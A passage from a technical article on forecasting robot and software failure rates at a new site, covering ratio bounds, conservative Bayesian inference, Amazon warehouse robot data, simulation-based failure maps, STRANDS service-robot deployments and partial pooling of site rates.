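In the two-warehouse example, the ratio is 0.6/0.9, or 0.67, for aisles and 0.4/0.1, or 4, for crossings. R is the larger ratio, 4. Multiplying Warehouse A's rate of 0.29 events per 1,000 hours by 4 gives a bound of 1.16 for Warehouse B, whose true rate is 0.86. B's rate would equal the bound if all of A's events had happened at crossings, and would be 0.19 if they had all happened in aisles.

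The main advantage is that A does not need to know where its failures happened, only its total failure rate and the shares of exposure at both sites, which position logs can supply. If A had failure counts for each context, it could reweight them to get a closer estimate. Neither calculation covers the badly lit crossings at B, which raised B's true rate to 2.06, well above the bound.

The same ratio applies to statistical upper bounds. Suppose A has run for 3,000 hours without an event, including 300 hours at crossings. Its 95% upper bound is one event per 1,000 hours, and the bound for B is four. With failure-free hours t_c in each context, the method accepts any set of rates for which the probability of no failures is at least 5%:

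Σ λ_c t_c ≤ 3

Assigning this whole allowance to crossings, the context with the largest v_c/t_c, gives the highest possible rate at B. That rate is 0.4 × 3/300, or four events per 1,000 hours. Bishop and Povyakalo show that this calculation is exact for failure rates over time and conservative for failures per demand.

They also describe the penalty as a loss of relevant evidence. A's 3,000 hours count as 3,000/4, or 750, hours at B. Those 750 hours are all 300 crossing hours and 450 of the 2,700 aisle hours, the largest subset with B's proportions of crossing and aisle time. The other 2,250 aisle hours do not lower B's bound.

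If A's record contains failures, B can multiply A's upper bound in the same way. With three failures in 10,000 hours, A's 95% upper bound is about 0.78 per 1,000 hours, which becomes 3.1 at B.

Contexts that are rare at the source can raise the bound sharply if they become more common in use. In an example from Bishop and Povyakalo, 3,000 failure-free tests are split among five classes, with only six tests in the rarest. If the test profile matches real use, the upper bound on the failure probability is 1 in 1,000. If the rarest class's share of use rises from 0.2% to 10.2%, R is 51 and the approximate bound becomes 51 in 1,000. An exact calculation gives 40 in 1,000. An older formula that they criticize gives about 2 in 1,000, which is dangerously optimistic.

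Extra tests in the rare class can reduce this penalty. With 300 more, the worst bound for any ten-point increase falls to about 2.2 in 1,000. Adding 300 tests to each of the five classes restores the original bound of 1 in 1,000 but requires 50% more testing. A developer who does not know the target's profile should therefore test rare contexts more than their expected shares would suggest.

### When the source never met a context

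If a context has zero share at the source and a positive share at the target, R is infinite. The source record then sets no upper limit on the target's failure rate, though the target may still be safe. For Ariane, the relevant context is a horizontal velocity high enough to overflow the integer. Ariane 4 never entered it during the 40 seconds in question, and Ariane 5 was bound to enter it on the flight 501 trajectory, so R would be infinite even with ten times as many Ariane 4 flights.

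A finite bound is still possible for failures per attempt, because a failure probability cannot exceed one. If 1% of the target's picks involve objects that the source never handled, those picks can add at most one percentage point to the overall failure probability. R then has to cover only the familiar objects. This bound is useful when new contexts are rare and failures are tolerable. For Ariane 5, the new context occurred on every flight, so the upper bound on the failure probability would have been one.

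Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, tries to avoid listing operating conditions by looking at the program's code instead. He counts how often each segment runs per test and how often it will run in the new use. The upper bound on the failure probability is then multiplied by

S = Σ (segment's share of all lines) × (new execution rate / old execution rate)

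This is an average over the code, because Bishop assumes a fault is equally likely to be in any line. He also assumes that a segment's failures increase in proportion to how often it runs. The factor again becomes infinite if a segment never ran in testing. To avoid this, Bishop assumes any fault in such a segment causes a failure every time the segment runs, then weights those failures by the probability that the segment contains a fault.

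He tested the method on a reactor-protection program with 12 known faults. When 10,000 test inputs were mostly near the middle of their ranges, six of the 140 executable segments never ran. Switching to evenly spread inputs raised the calculated bound by a factor of 115, while the opposite switch lowered it by 10%. The actual failure rates stayed below the rescaled bounds in both directions. A second program, with 28 known faults, gave factors of 3.8 and 1.1 for switches in opposite directions. Evidence therefore transferred much better from varied use to narrow use than from narrow to varied, which favours testing robots at a varied site first.

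The code-based method would have missed the Ariane fault, however. The faulty conversion also ran on Ariane 4 flights and only the value it converted was new, so counting how often it ran would have shown no important change. Bishop recognizes that failures can increase while the execution rate stays the same if more of the inputs trigger the fault. The problem is worse for many learned policies, because a neural network often performs the same sequence of calculations on every camera image. Developers can learn little from counts of executed code about what such a robot sees and does, so they have to describe it themselves.

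### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers often have reasons to trust a system besides its failure-free record, such as careful design or formal checks. Bayesian inference can include these reasons in a prior distribution, which gives the plausibility of each possible failure probability before testing, and then update that distribution with the test results. But few engineers can justify an entire distribution, and with no observed failures the estimate depends heavily on the prior's shape.

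Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few statements about the prior. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe a basic version in which the assessor gives a probability θ that the system's failure probability is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The assessor may also give a lowest possible value for the failure probability, which can be zero. Many priors fit these statements, and the method finds the one that gives the least support for the claim.

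Suppose the claim is that the failure probability is at most b, which is higher than ε, and the robot has completed n independent tasks without a failure. If its failure probability is x, the probability of this record is (1−x)^n. The least favourable prior places all of θ exactly at ε, because a clean record gives less support to ε than to any lower value. It places the remaining 1−θ just above b, where the claim is false but a clean record is still as likely as possible. By Bayes' rule, the assessor's confidence in the claim is then

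θ(1−ε)^n / [θ(1−ε)^n + (1−θ)(1−b)^n]

For example, an assessor might be 80% confident that a robot fails in at most 1 in 10,000 tasks and want to claim that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000. After 1,000 failure-free tasks, confidence in the claim is at least 91%. It reaches 95% after about 1,730 tasks. If the initial confidence were 50%, reaching 95% would take about 3,270 tasks, and at 10% it would take 5,710.

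The method protects against an unfavourable choice of prior, but only among priors that fit the assessor's stated beliefs. If the assessor had no good reason for the 80% figure, the result is too optimistic, so the evidence for that figure needs as much scrutiny as the test record.

The formula also assumes that tasks are independent. Salako and Zhao extend the method to assessors who doubt this. If a robot's failures come in clusters, it can run for a long time between clusters without failing, so a failure-free run is weaker evidence of reliability. They find that an assessor who starts with too little confidence can eventually become less confident as failure-free tests accumulate. In some cases, a record with a few failures supports a claim better than a record with none.

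*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) applies conservative Bayesian inference to an underwater robot that searches for a valve panel and turns the valves. It models a mission as a set of states, such as searching, low visibility in muddy water, completion and catastrophic failure, with a probability for each move between them. The probability of moving from low visibility to catastrophic failure is the hardest to estimate, because designers usually change the robot after a catastrophe, which makes the old data obsolete.

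For that probability, they assume an assessor who is 90% confident that a catastrophic failure from this state is impossible, so θ now refers to a failure probability of exactly zero. The worst prior places the other 10% at a single positive value. After n failure-free moves out of the low-visibility state, they bound the expected failure probability by choosing a value of 1/(n+1), which is large enough to matter but small enough to make a clean record plausible. For large n, the bound is approximately

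(1−θ) / (θ × e × n)

where e is about 2.718. With θ = 0.9, this is about 0.041/n.

After 49 simulated missions, the estimate is 3.2 in 100,000, against a true value in the simulation of 1 in 100,000. By the formula above, this estimate corresponds to about 1,280 failure-free moves. Without a prior belief, the 95% upper bound from that many moves would be about 2.3 in 1,000, roughly 70 times higher. The first figure is an expected value and the second a confidence bound, but most of the gap comes from the assessor's initial 90% confidence.

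Zhao and colleagues combine this estimate with those for the other moves and calculate a probability of catastrophic failure in the next mission of between 0.8 and 1.6 in 1,000. The experiment's 50 missions are simulated, with values based on information from PANDORA, an underwater robotics project, although the abstract mentions data from a real deployment. The true probabilities stay the same in every mission. The experiment therefore shows that the method can work when conditions do not change, but does not test whether its estimates transfer to different water.

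If the robot were transferred to a harsher site, the estimated probability of catastrophic failure would keep falling with every failure-free move, even if the true probability had risen. Using the old record also requires a belief that the new site is no worse, as in the calculation for driverless cars in winter and summer. The Ariane 5 engineers could have checked such a belief before launch by comparing the horizontal velocities on the two planned trajectories with the limit in the software.

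## Amazon's stowing robot and failure rates by context

Reweighting a failure rate to match a new site's mix of work requires separate failure counts for each context. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) reports such counts for an Amazon robot that packs goods onto shelves in a working warehouse.

The shelves are fabric pods, four-sided bookcases divided into bins, with elastic bands across each bin to hold the items in. Mobile robots carry the pods to a stowing station. One machine pulls the bands aside, and a robot arm grips an item between two small conveyor belts and feeds it into the bin. Matching software selects an item and a bin from up to 32 waiting items and 52 bins, along with a way to stow the item. In a direct insert, the arm places the item upright in free space. In a stack, it lays the item flat in free space. In a sweep, it first makes room by pushing other items aside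 with a thin metal plank.

### Four outcomes

The system had completed over 500,000 stows, and Hudson and colleagues analysed the latest 100,000 attempts. The exposure is therefore a number of attempts, not hours. Human observers checked each attempt against four definitions:

- A success puts the item in the bin without dropping or damaging anything.
- An unproductive cycle leaves the item in the gripper, and the robot returns it to the queue for another try.
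- A drop, which Amazon calls "amnesty", means that the held item or one already in the pod falls to the floor.
- Damage means that the robot harms the held item or one already in the pod.

The observers also used the label "other" for problems such as an item sticking out of its bin. Hudson and colleagues count drops, damage and these other problems as defects. When they break down results by behaviour, they combine direct inserts with stacks and report only total defects, without separate figures for drops or damage.

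| Outcome | Direct inserts and stacks (79,795) | Sweeps (20,204) | All attempts (100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 90.7% | 66.7% | 85.9% |
| Unproductive cycle | 5.7% | 23.7% | 9.3% |
| Any defect | 3.6% | 9.7% | 4.8% |
| Drop | – | – | 3.8% |
| Damage | – | – | 0.24% |
| Other | – | – | 0.82% |

The robot's failure rate is 14.1% if every unsuccessful attempt counts, 4.8% if only defects count and 0.24% if only damage counts. These differences matter in practice because an unproductive cycle wastes less than 20 seconds, while a person has to deal with a dropped item.

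Many sweeps were unproductive because the plank could not get between an item and the bin wall, or because it made less room than the software had predicted from the camera images. Direct inserts and stacks failed mainly because of calibration errors and uncertainty about the held item's position and shape.

The elastic bands were the leading cause of drops. They still overlapped the opening on 4.8% of stows and could fling an item back out, which accounts for 19% of drops. That is roughly 15 drops per 100 stows with overlapping bands, compared with about 3 per 100 from all other causes. Some other drops happened because the sensors did not detect that an item had caught on the bin. For example, a soft toy in a plastic bag bent downwards and slid off the edge.

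More than a quarter of the damage came from items hitting the floor. Another 14% was damage to books during insertion, and 10% came from the gripper crushing light boxes, because it squeezes every item with the same force. The three kinds of defect add up exactly to the total, so an item that fell and broke appears to count as damage rather than as a drop.

### Standardising to a fuller warehouse

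Statisticians use the term direct standardisation for reweighting context rates to a target's mix. Suppose a second warehouse has fuller bins, so half of its stows are sweeps instead of a fifth. Its expected defect rate is

0.5 × 3.60% + 0.5 × 9.68% = 6.64%

Without separate counts, the bound from the largest ratio of shares would be about 12%, which is a much less useful forecast.

Drops and damage are harder to forecast because the published counts do not break them down by behaviour. One option is to assume that sweeps and other stows produce the same mix of defects, with 78% drops and 5% damage. Another is to calculate the most extreme results that the totals allow, which for damage means assigning all 244 cases first to sweeps and then to the other stows.

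| Outcome | First warehouse | Fuller warehouse, same blend of defects | Range the totals allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 3.77% | 5.18% | 4.0–6.0% |
| Damage | 0.24% | 0.34% | 0.15–0.60% |

Drops must increase, but damage could rise or fall. One more line in the published results would show which. Damage is the outcome that Hudson and colleagues say can make the system commercially unviable.

The standard error shows how far the forecast might be off because of chance in the source data. If context c has share v_c at the target, and n_c attempts at the source gave a failure rate of p_c, then

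standard error = √( Σ v_c² × p_c(1 − p_c) / n_c )

The defect rate of 6.64% has a standard error of 0.11 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from 6.43% to 6.85%. Chance is a minor concern because there were so many attempts of both kinds.

Sampling error becomes a major problem if the target relies on a behaviour that was rare at the source. One kind of sweep, the item push, first pushes an item deeper into the bin to make room for the plank. Hudson and colleagues do not count item pushes separately, so suppose there were 200, with 24 defects (12%). If a target site used item pushes for 30% of its stows, other sweeps for 20% and direct inserts or stacks for the rest, its forecast defect rate would be 7.3%. The standard error would be 0.69 points, six times higher than before. The 200 item pushes are 0.2% of the data but account for 99% of the variance. Another 600 item pushes would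 halve the standard error, while another 100,000 direct inserts would barely change it.

The formula is unreliable for rare outcomes. At the overall damage rate, 200 item pushes would most likely cause no damage, and the formula would then give a standard error of zero for item pushes. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1.5%. With a 30% share, item pushes could contribute as much as 0.45 percentage points to the site's damage rate, nearly twice the first warehouse's overall damage rate.

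The formula also treats attempts as independent, but the robot stows about eight items in each pod face before the pod leaves. If outcomes within a group of eight had a correlation of 0.1, the standard errors would be about 30% larger.

### When the rates change with the mix

The 6.64% forecast assumes that each behaviour fails as often in the fuller warehouse as in the first. This is doubtful because the matching software prefers direct inserts and uses sweeps when there is too little room. Sweeps therefore have more defects partly because they are harder and partly because the robot performs them in more crowded bins. Fuller bins could make both sweeps and direct inserts harder, and the forecast would then be too low.

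In addition, the matching software chooses the behaviour, so an operator cannot measure the mix of behaviours just by inspecting the building. The operator could photograph pods at the new site and run the software on the images to see which behaviours it would choose. Bin fullness and item type would be better contexts because they exist before the robot acts.

Other conditions could change even if the mix of behaviours stayed the same. If the bands at a new site got in the way twice as often, drops would rise from 3.8% to about 4.4%. The rates also depend on people removing damaged items and liquids before they reach the robot, so a site with less careful screening would give the robot a different set of items.

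A newer version of the matching software makes this problem worse. It estimates the probability p that each possible stow will succeed, then compares the expected number of stows per hour:

expected rate = p × (N + 1)/(T + t₁) + (1 − p) × N/(T + t₀)

Here N is the number of successful stows so far, T is the time they took, and t₁ and t₀ are the times for a successful and a failed attempt. When crowded pods have kept N low, the software accepts riskier stows. In a trial, the software raised the average from 308 to 326 stows per hour. At a fuller warehouse, it would probably attempt more difficult stows of every kind, so the failure rate within each behaviour would rise even though the robot would be no worse at any particular stow.

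### Predicting failure for each attempt

A model that estimates the failure probability of each attempt from the item, grasp and scene can avoid some of these problems. Let f(x) be the predicted failure probability for an attempt with details x. For n attempts that represent the target site's work, the forecast is

site failure rate = (1/n) Σ f(x_i)

The calculation with two groups of behaviours is a simple version in which f has only two possible values.

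*Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (Wang, van Baar et al., 2025) describes such a model for an Amazon arm that lifts items from cluttered piles with several suction cups. The model's inputs are colour and depth images of the pile, the pick location, the angle of the tool and which cups are active. The team first trained a network to fill in missing parts of 343,000 images, then on the outcomes of about 275,000 real picks.

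Wang and colleagues measured the model mainly by its AUC, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen successful pick higher than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking 100%. The model scored 90.6%, about four points more than an earlier model that used features designed by engineers. After a trial of about 17,000 picks, they estimated that the model could reduce mispicks by 38% and drops by 41%.

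### Why the model needs calibration at the target site

A model with a high AUC is useful for choosing between picks, but its probabilities can still be inaccurate. Halving every predicted failure probability would leave the ranking and the AUC unchanged but would also halve the forecast for the site. Forecasting requires calibration, which means predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. In the example from *Improved GQ-CNN* (2018), about 60% of grasps with predicted success probabilities between 55% and 65% should succeed.

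Training often disturbs this match because failures are rare. Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023), in *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success*, trained a model for Amazon's package-sorting robots on about 395,000 picks. They included extra failures deliberately, so 15.1% of the training picks were failures, compared with 5.6% in one of their evaluation sets. If the extra failures are otherwise typical, this correction works:

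corrected failure odds = model's failure odds × (failure odds in operation / failure odds in training)

The ratio in brackets is 0.059/0.178, or one third. A raw failure score of 30% corresponds to odds of 0.43. The correction reduces these odds to 0.14, which is a probability of 12.5%.

The same correction may not work at a new site, because failures there may differ in more than how common they are. A sizeable part of the failures that Li and colleagues examined came from causes missing from the model's inputs, such as worn suction cups. The arms, tools and surfaces also varied between work cells. The model could receive identical images from two sites and make identical predictions, even though one site dropped more packages because it replaced its cups less often.

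An operator therefore needs some outcomes from the target. Suppose the model predicts 100 failures in 2,000 picks there and the robot has 160. The observed rate is 8%, with a standard error of 0.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The operator can multiply the predicted odds of failure for every pick by the same factor, chosen so that the predicted failures add up to 160, then check the predictions for boxes and bags separately. If the bags still fail more often than predicted, a single factor is not enough to correct the model.

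Conformal prediction needs local data for the same reason. It uses calibration scenes with known outcomes to decide when a model can predict "success" alone and when it must include both "success" and "failure". At a chosen error level of 10%, the prediction includes the true outcome at least 90% of the time on average. *Pose accuracy is not grasp reliability* (2026) notes that this guarantee requires the calibration and test cases to be exchangeable, meaning nothing known beforehand distinguishes them. Scenes from a warehouse with different packages or older suction cups would not meet this requirement. Even with suitable scenes, the guarantee does not mean that 90% of the picks labelled "success" will succeed.

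### How the robot's choices bias the data

Logs record the outcomes of grasps that the robot chose, so they provide little information about those it avoided. In the data that Wang and colleagues used, about 8% of picks failed when the robot chose them in the normal way. About 19% failed in a separate set of random picks, which included more partly hidden items.

Li and colleagues measured the effect of the choice rule more directly by splitting about seven million of the fleet's picks among six rules. The failure rate ranged from 6.3%, when a learned model ranked the packages and picks, to 9.4%, when the robot took the highest unobstructed packages first and chose random points on them. A measured rate therefore applies to the robot together with its choice rule. At another site, a wall or a different arm could prevent the preferred grasps, and the robot would have to use grasps with few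 recorded attempts.

Some deliberate variety in the training data helps. When Li and colleagues replaced about a tenth of their training picks with ones at more random positions, the AUC on such picks rose from 80.2% to 84.8%, with no loss on picks near the centre. Hudson and colleagues let the stowing robot relax its safety margins or choose a behaviour at random up to 5% of the time. Most of their other data came from large items in spaces that barely fitted them, because the software favoured these matches. This variety causes some extra failures, so it is better suited to failures that only waste a cycle than to those that break glassware.

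Choosing the grasp with the highest predicted success rate causes another bias. Suppose a robot has ten possible grasps, each with a true success probability of 90%, and the model's estimates scatter around 90% with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 94.6%. The model is right on average across all grasps, but it predicts a 5.4% failure rate for the chosen ones when the true rate is 10%. *ActiveGrasp* (2025), which reports a calibration error of 0.02 in simulation, argues that executing the grasp with the highest calibrated prediction guarantees its success rate. That is true only if the calibration holds for the chosen grasps, so calibration needs to be checked on those grasps.

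A better choice rule can also reduce one kind of failure while increasing another. Li, Keipour and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, tested software that adjusts a grasp before the robot tries it. Over a million picks with each version, missed picks fell from 2.23% to 1.80%, but picks of several packages at once rose slightly, from 0.84% to 0.89%. The underlying model had learned only from missed picks. An operator who updates this software needs new rates for both kinds of failure.

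### Mapping failures in simulation with ROBOGATE

Real logs contain few examples of rare warehouse conditions. Some researchers use image and video models to predict results in these conditions, while *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) uses a physics simulator. In each simulated trial, a robot arm tries to pick up an object and place it elsewhere. Kim varies eight parameters: friction, mass, centre-of-mass position, object size, object shape, placement, the number of obstacles and errors in the arm's joint positions.

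The first stage spreads 10,000 trials evenly over these parameters for a Franka Panda, an arm with a two-fingered gripper. Kim then divides the range of each continuous parameter into ten bins and finds those with success rates between 30% and 70%. A second stage runs 10,000 more trials where these ranges overlap. Trials there are informative because the outcome is least predictable. These two stages and another 10,000 trials on a different arm, the UR5e, take under 14 hours in total on one workstation.

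The Franka succeeded in 33.3% of the first set of trials and 63.9% of the second. The robot and controller were the same in both sets, so the difference comes from the choice of conditions, and neither figure is a forecast of the success rate at any site.

Kim fitted a statistical model that predicts failure from the parameters. Its AUC was 75.4% with the first stage alone and 78.0% with both. For friction μ and mass m in kilograms, the line where half of attempts succeed is

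μ = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

A 100-gram object needs friction of about 0.43 to reach 50%. For a 1-kilogram object, the formula gives 0.82, although Kim gives 0.62 in the text. Above about 1.4 kilograms, the required friction exceeds the highest value tested.

Kim suggests an operating limit of about 0.49 for friction, the value at which the fitted model predicts 50% success. This is far too lenient, since a robot just inside the limit would fail almost half the time. Kim's standard for deployment is 92% success. By the same model, even a 100-gram object would need friction of about 1.1 to reach 92%, close to the highest value tested, 1.2.

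Concentrating trials at the boundary is also a poor way to estimate a site's overall failure rate, though it is better for deciding which objects to exclude. To estimate the overall rate most efficiently, the number of trials in each context should be proportional to v√(p(1 − p)), where v is the context's share of the work at the target site and p is its failure rate. If 90% of a site's picks are in conditions where 1% fail, and 1% are in conditions where half fail, the easier conditions should get about 18 times as many trials as the harder ones.

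These maps describe a scripted controller, which follows programmed steps. Kim also tested seven learned policies on 68 simulated industrial scenarios, and all seven failed every time, while the scripted controller always succeeded. One of the policies, a version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, had succeeded in 97.65% of trials on a benchmark in another simulator. Kim attributes the gap to differences in image rendering, physics and scenes, but these all changed at once, so their effects cannot be separated. The test set-up may also have mishandled camera images for the learned policies. The scripted controller's success does not rule this out, because it may not need those images.

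Simulation can also remove a failure by design. The simulated UR5e's suction gripper locks onto objects on contact, so it never drops anything, whereas Amazon's real suction robots do. The UR5e trials also varied only five parameters and left out friction, so their 74.3% success rate is not comparable with the Franka's. Neither simulation includes worn suction cups or elastic bands. Kim plans 500 trials on a real Franka, in easy and difficult conditions, to find out whether the boundary formula holds numerically or only in its general shape.

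## One service robot system in a care home and an office

The stowing robot's figures come from a single warehouse, so they can't be used to measure how much a robot's failure rate varies between buildings. STRANDS, a European research project, ran one type of robot in a care home and an office in 2014 and again in 2015. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) reports the running time, distance, tasks and number of runs for each of the four deployments.

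The care home and the office both used the SCITOS A5, a wheeled robot that runs for 12 hours on a charge and docks itself at a charging station. The robots ran the same core software, but each site had its own map and tasks. At the Haus der Barmherzigkeit, a large care home for elderly people in Vienna, the robot guided visitors, showed the date and the menu on its touch screen and helped in walking therapy. At an office of the security company G4S in Tewkesbury, England, the robot checked whether fire exits were open, recorded the objects on desks and looked for people moving in unusual ways.

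A continuous run is a period in which the robot stays available for autonomous work. It ends when the system fails and cannot recover, or when an expert has to step in even though the robot has not requested help. Jobs that on-site staff can easily do themselves do not end a run. In this section, a failure is any event that ends a run.

| | Care home 2014 | Office 2014 | Care home 2015 | Office 2015 |
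|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous runs | 18 | 18 | 5 | 2 |
| Total running time (days) | 20.8 | 21.0 | 27.3 | 35.1 |
| Longest run (days) | 7.1 | 6.8 | 15.3 | 28.0 |
| Distance (km) | 27.9 | 20.6 | 23.4 | 44.3 |
| Tasks completed | 1,985 | 963 | 865 | 4,631 |
| Share of permitted time spent on tasks | 39% | 18% | 54% | 51% |

The running time includes nights and charging, although the robots usually worked only in office hours. Counting parked hours makes sense for computer crashes, which can happen at any hour, but it would distort a collision rate.

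### What ended each run

All seven runs in 2015 ended in an interruption, so the number of runs that year equals the number of interruptions. A decorator switching the robot off ended one run, bugs in the project's own software ended two, and faults in other software or hardware ended four. The 28-day run in the office stopped when the motors no longer responded to commands, a fault that a firmware update later fixed.

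Hawes and colleagues do not list how each run ended in 2014, but they attribute most of that year's failures to software components that crashed or locked up. If the last run at each site ended because the deployment was over, each site had 17 interruptions instead of 18, and the rates would be only 6% lower. At the office in 2015, wrongly counting one such run as an interruption would have doubled the rate.

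Whether to count the run involving the decorator depends on what the figure is for. An operator forecasting call-outs at a new site should include it, since decorators visit other buildings too, but an engineer comparing software should leave it out. The site where it happened is not stated, so removing it leaves either four interruptions at the care home and two at the office, or five and one. The care home's rate per day is then 2.6 or 6.4 times the office's.

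In other projects, a run can end for reasons other than failure. Hawes and colleagues compare their robots with the CoBots, four office robots that covered 1,006 km in 3,199 runs over three years. The CoBots could not charge themselves, so a run had to end when the battery ran low, even if nothing had gone wrong. Counting every ending as a failure would give 60 failures per day of running time.

Stuede, Westermann and colleagues (2021), in *Sobi*, report on a guide robot that patrolled one floor of a university building in Hannover for 12 working days. They define a run as STRANDS does. Supervisors had to step in four times without a request. Twice the software failed to send the robot to its charger, once programs kept restarting in a deadlock, and once the robot shut down after failing to dock. The average run lasted 56.7 hours, which implies about five runs in 12 days. Since there were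 only four interventions, the last run probably ended with the trial.

Sobi also requested remote help from its supervisors nine times, usually because it was lost or its way was blocked. Each request usually took a supervisor less than a minute. These requests do not count as interruptions, but including them would raise the number of interruptions from 4 to 13.

The STRANDS robots also relied on bystanders. When something pressed a robot's bumper, a safety cut-off stopped the motors, and the robot asked people nearby to push it clear. The robots recovered this way 177 times in the 2015 deployments. The same bumps could have left a robot stranded in an empty building, so a site's interruption rate depends partly on how many helpful people are around.

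Logging the cause of each problem lets researchers apply a different definition of failure later. For long deployments in aged care, *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends logging missed dockings, lost network connections, clock drift and recovery time.

### Interruptions per day, kilometre and task

Dividing the number of runs by each measure of exposure gives three comparisons of the same two sites.

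| Interruptions | Care home 2014 | Office 2014 | Care home 2015 | Office 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per day | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.057 |
| Per 100 km | 64 | 87 | 21 | 4.5 |
| Per 1,000 tasks | 9.1 | 18.7 | 5.8 | 0.43 |

In 2014, the two sites had almost the same failure rate per day, but the office's rate per task was about twice the care home's. In 2015, the care home's failure rate was about three times the office's per day, five times per kilometre and 13 times per task.

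The daily and per-task comparisons differ because the robots completed different numbers of tasks per day, for a different reason each year. In 2014, the office robot spent 18% of its permitted time on tasks and the care home robot 39%, so the office robot completed about half as many tasks in the same number of days. In 2015, both robots were busy for about half of their permitted time, but the office robot completed 132 tasks a day and the care home robot 32, because checking a door is quick while displaying information to residents can take tens of minutes. The care home's rate per task that year was therefore 3.2 × 4.2, or about 13, times the office's.

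We can compare the units by using the care home's rate to forecast interruptions at the office:

| Forecast for the office | From days | From kilometres | From tasks | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 18 | 13 | 9 | 18 |
| 2015 | 6 | 9 | 27 | 2 |

Failures per day gave the best forecast in both comparisons, but there were only two. The causes of the failures make this plausible. Software that locks up after running for too long, a faulty USB driver or a loose power cable can stop a robot however many doors it has checked that day. The extra tasks at the office added a lot to the denominator of the per-task failure rate without adding much risk.

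The number of doorways passed would probably be a better measure of exposure for navigation failures than days or distance, because the successful recoveries at the office clustered near doors and desks. In 2015, the robots made 2,288 attempts to recover from a pressed bumper, a blocked path or wheels stuck on carpet, and 900 succeeded. A robot could try many times to get out of one difficult spot, so these totals are not counts of separate failures.

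A site can have both kinds of failure, and then no single unit is right. Suppose a robot has 0.05 computer faults per day and gets permanently stuck 0.5 times per 100 km. It would have 0.055 interruptions per day at a site where it drives 1 km a day, and 0.1 at a site where it drives 10 km a day. Applying the first site's daily rate to the second would forecast 0.055 interruptions per day, just over half the true figure. Applying its rate per kilometre would forecast 0.55, more than five times the true figure. Separate rates for computer faults and for getting stuck would give the right forecast at both sites, but seven interruptions are too few to estimate them.

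### Testing whether sites share a rate

The care home's higher daily interruption rate in 2015 could be due to chance. The care home had 44% of the running time that year, so if both sites shared one rate, each of the seven interruptions had a 44% chance of happening there. Under that assumption, a homogeneity test gives a probability of about 25% for a split at least as unlikely as the observed five in the care home and two in the office. This is weak evidence that the sites' rates differed.

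The probability would be about 5% if interruptions depended on distance and about 0.15% if they depended on the number of tasks. An analyst who used tasks would conclude with some confidence that the care home was a harder place for the robot, even though most of the apparent difference came from the care home's longer tasks. Analysts should therefore choose the unit of exposure before the test, based on what is known about the causes of failure.

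Nuclear engineers faced the same problem decades ago, because serious equipment failures are rare at any one plant. NUREG/CR-6823, a handbook on estimating failure rates for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes tests for deciding whether plants may be pooled. For many sites, the usual test adds up

Σ (x_i − e_i)² / e_i

where x_i is the number of failures at site i and e_i is the number expected there if every site had the same rate. With n sites, the analyst compares the sum with a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. A large sum means that the sites differ by more than chance would explain.

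*Bayesian Modeling of Population Variability* (Kelly and Atwood, 2008) gives data from 23 sources on nuclear plants losing their outside power supply, with 29 losses in 332 years of operation. The chi-squared sum for these data is 31.9, and a value at least that high would occur about 8% of the time if all the rates were equal. An analyst using the usual 5% threshold would not reject a shared rate, although the chi-squared approximation is rough when the expected count for each source is only about one.

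A test that fails to reject a shared failure rate does not show that the sites have the same rate. If the care home's true daily rate had been three times the office's, a test on a record with seven interruptions would have detected the difference at the 5% level only about a third of the time. With so few failures, the result depends mostly on the amount of data. If the test result is used to either merge the sites or keep them entirely apart, one more failure can change the result and make the forecast jump.

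### Partial pooling

Full pooling treats the sites as one. For 2015, this gives 7 interruptions in 62.5 days, or 0.11 per day at both sites. No pooling estimates each site's rate separately, giving 0.18 and 0.057 per day. Partial pooling assumes that the rates differ but come from a common distribution, which describes how much rates tend to vary between sites of this kind.

The model has two stages. Site i has its own rate λ_i, and the number of failures in T_i days follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ_i T_i. The rates themselves come from a gamma distribution, a flexible distribution for positive numbers:

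p(λ) ∝ λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ)

Its mean is a/b and its variance is a/b², where a is called the shape and b, measured here in days, is called the rate. To avoid confusing b with the failure rate, it helps to think of a as the number of imaginary failures and b as the number of imaginary days in which they occurred.

After x failures in T days, the likelihood is proportional to λ^x e^(−λT). Multiplying this by the gamma distribution gives

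p(λ | x) ∝ λ^(a+x−1) e^(−(b+T)λ)

This is another gamma distribution, with shape a + x and rate b + T. The imaginary record and the real one simply add up. The mean is

(a + x)/(b + T) = w × (x/T) + (1 − w) × (a/b), where w = T/(T + b)

The estimate is a weighted average of the site's own rate and the mean for sites of its kind. The weight on the site's own rate, w, gets closer to one as the site's record gets longer, so the estimate for a site with a short record is close to the mean. If failure rates differ a lot between sites, b is small and each site's own record gets more weight.

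Kelly and Atwood find that a shape of 2.1 and a rate of 23 years fit the power supply data best. Applying the formula to three of the records shows what partial pooling changes.

| Record | No pooling (per year) | Partial pooling | Full pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 loss in 3.9 years | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 5 losses in 21.5 years | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 0 losses in 26.3 years | 0 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

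The first site has the highest observed rate, but one event in four years is weak evidence that it is worse than the others. Partial pooling gives it a lower estimated rate than the site with five losses, and replaces the third site's rate of zero with a small positive one.

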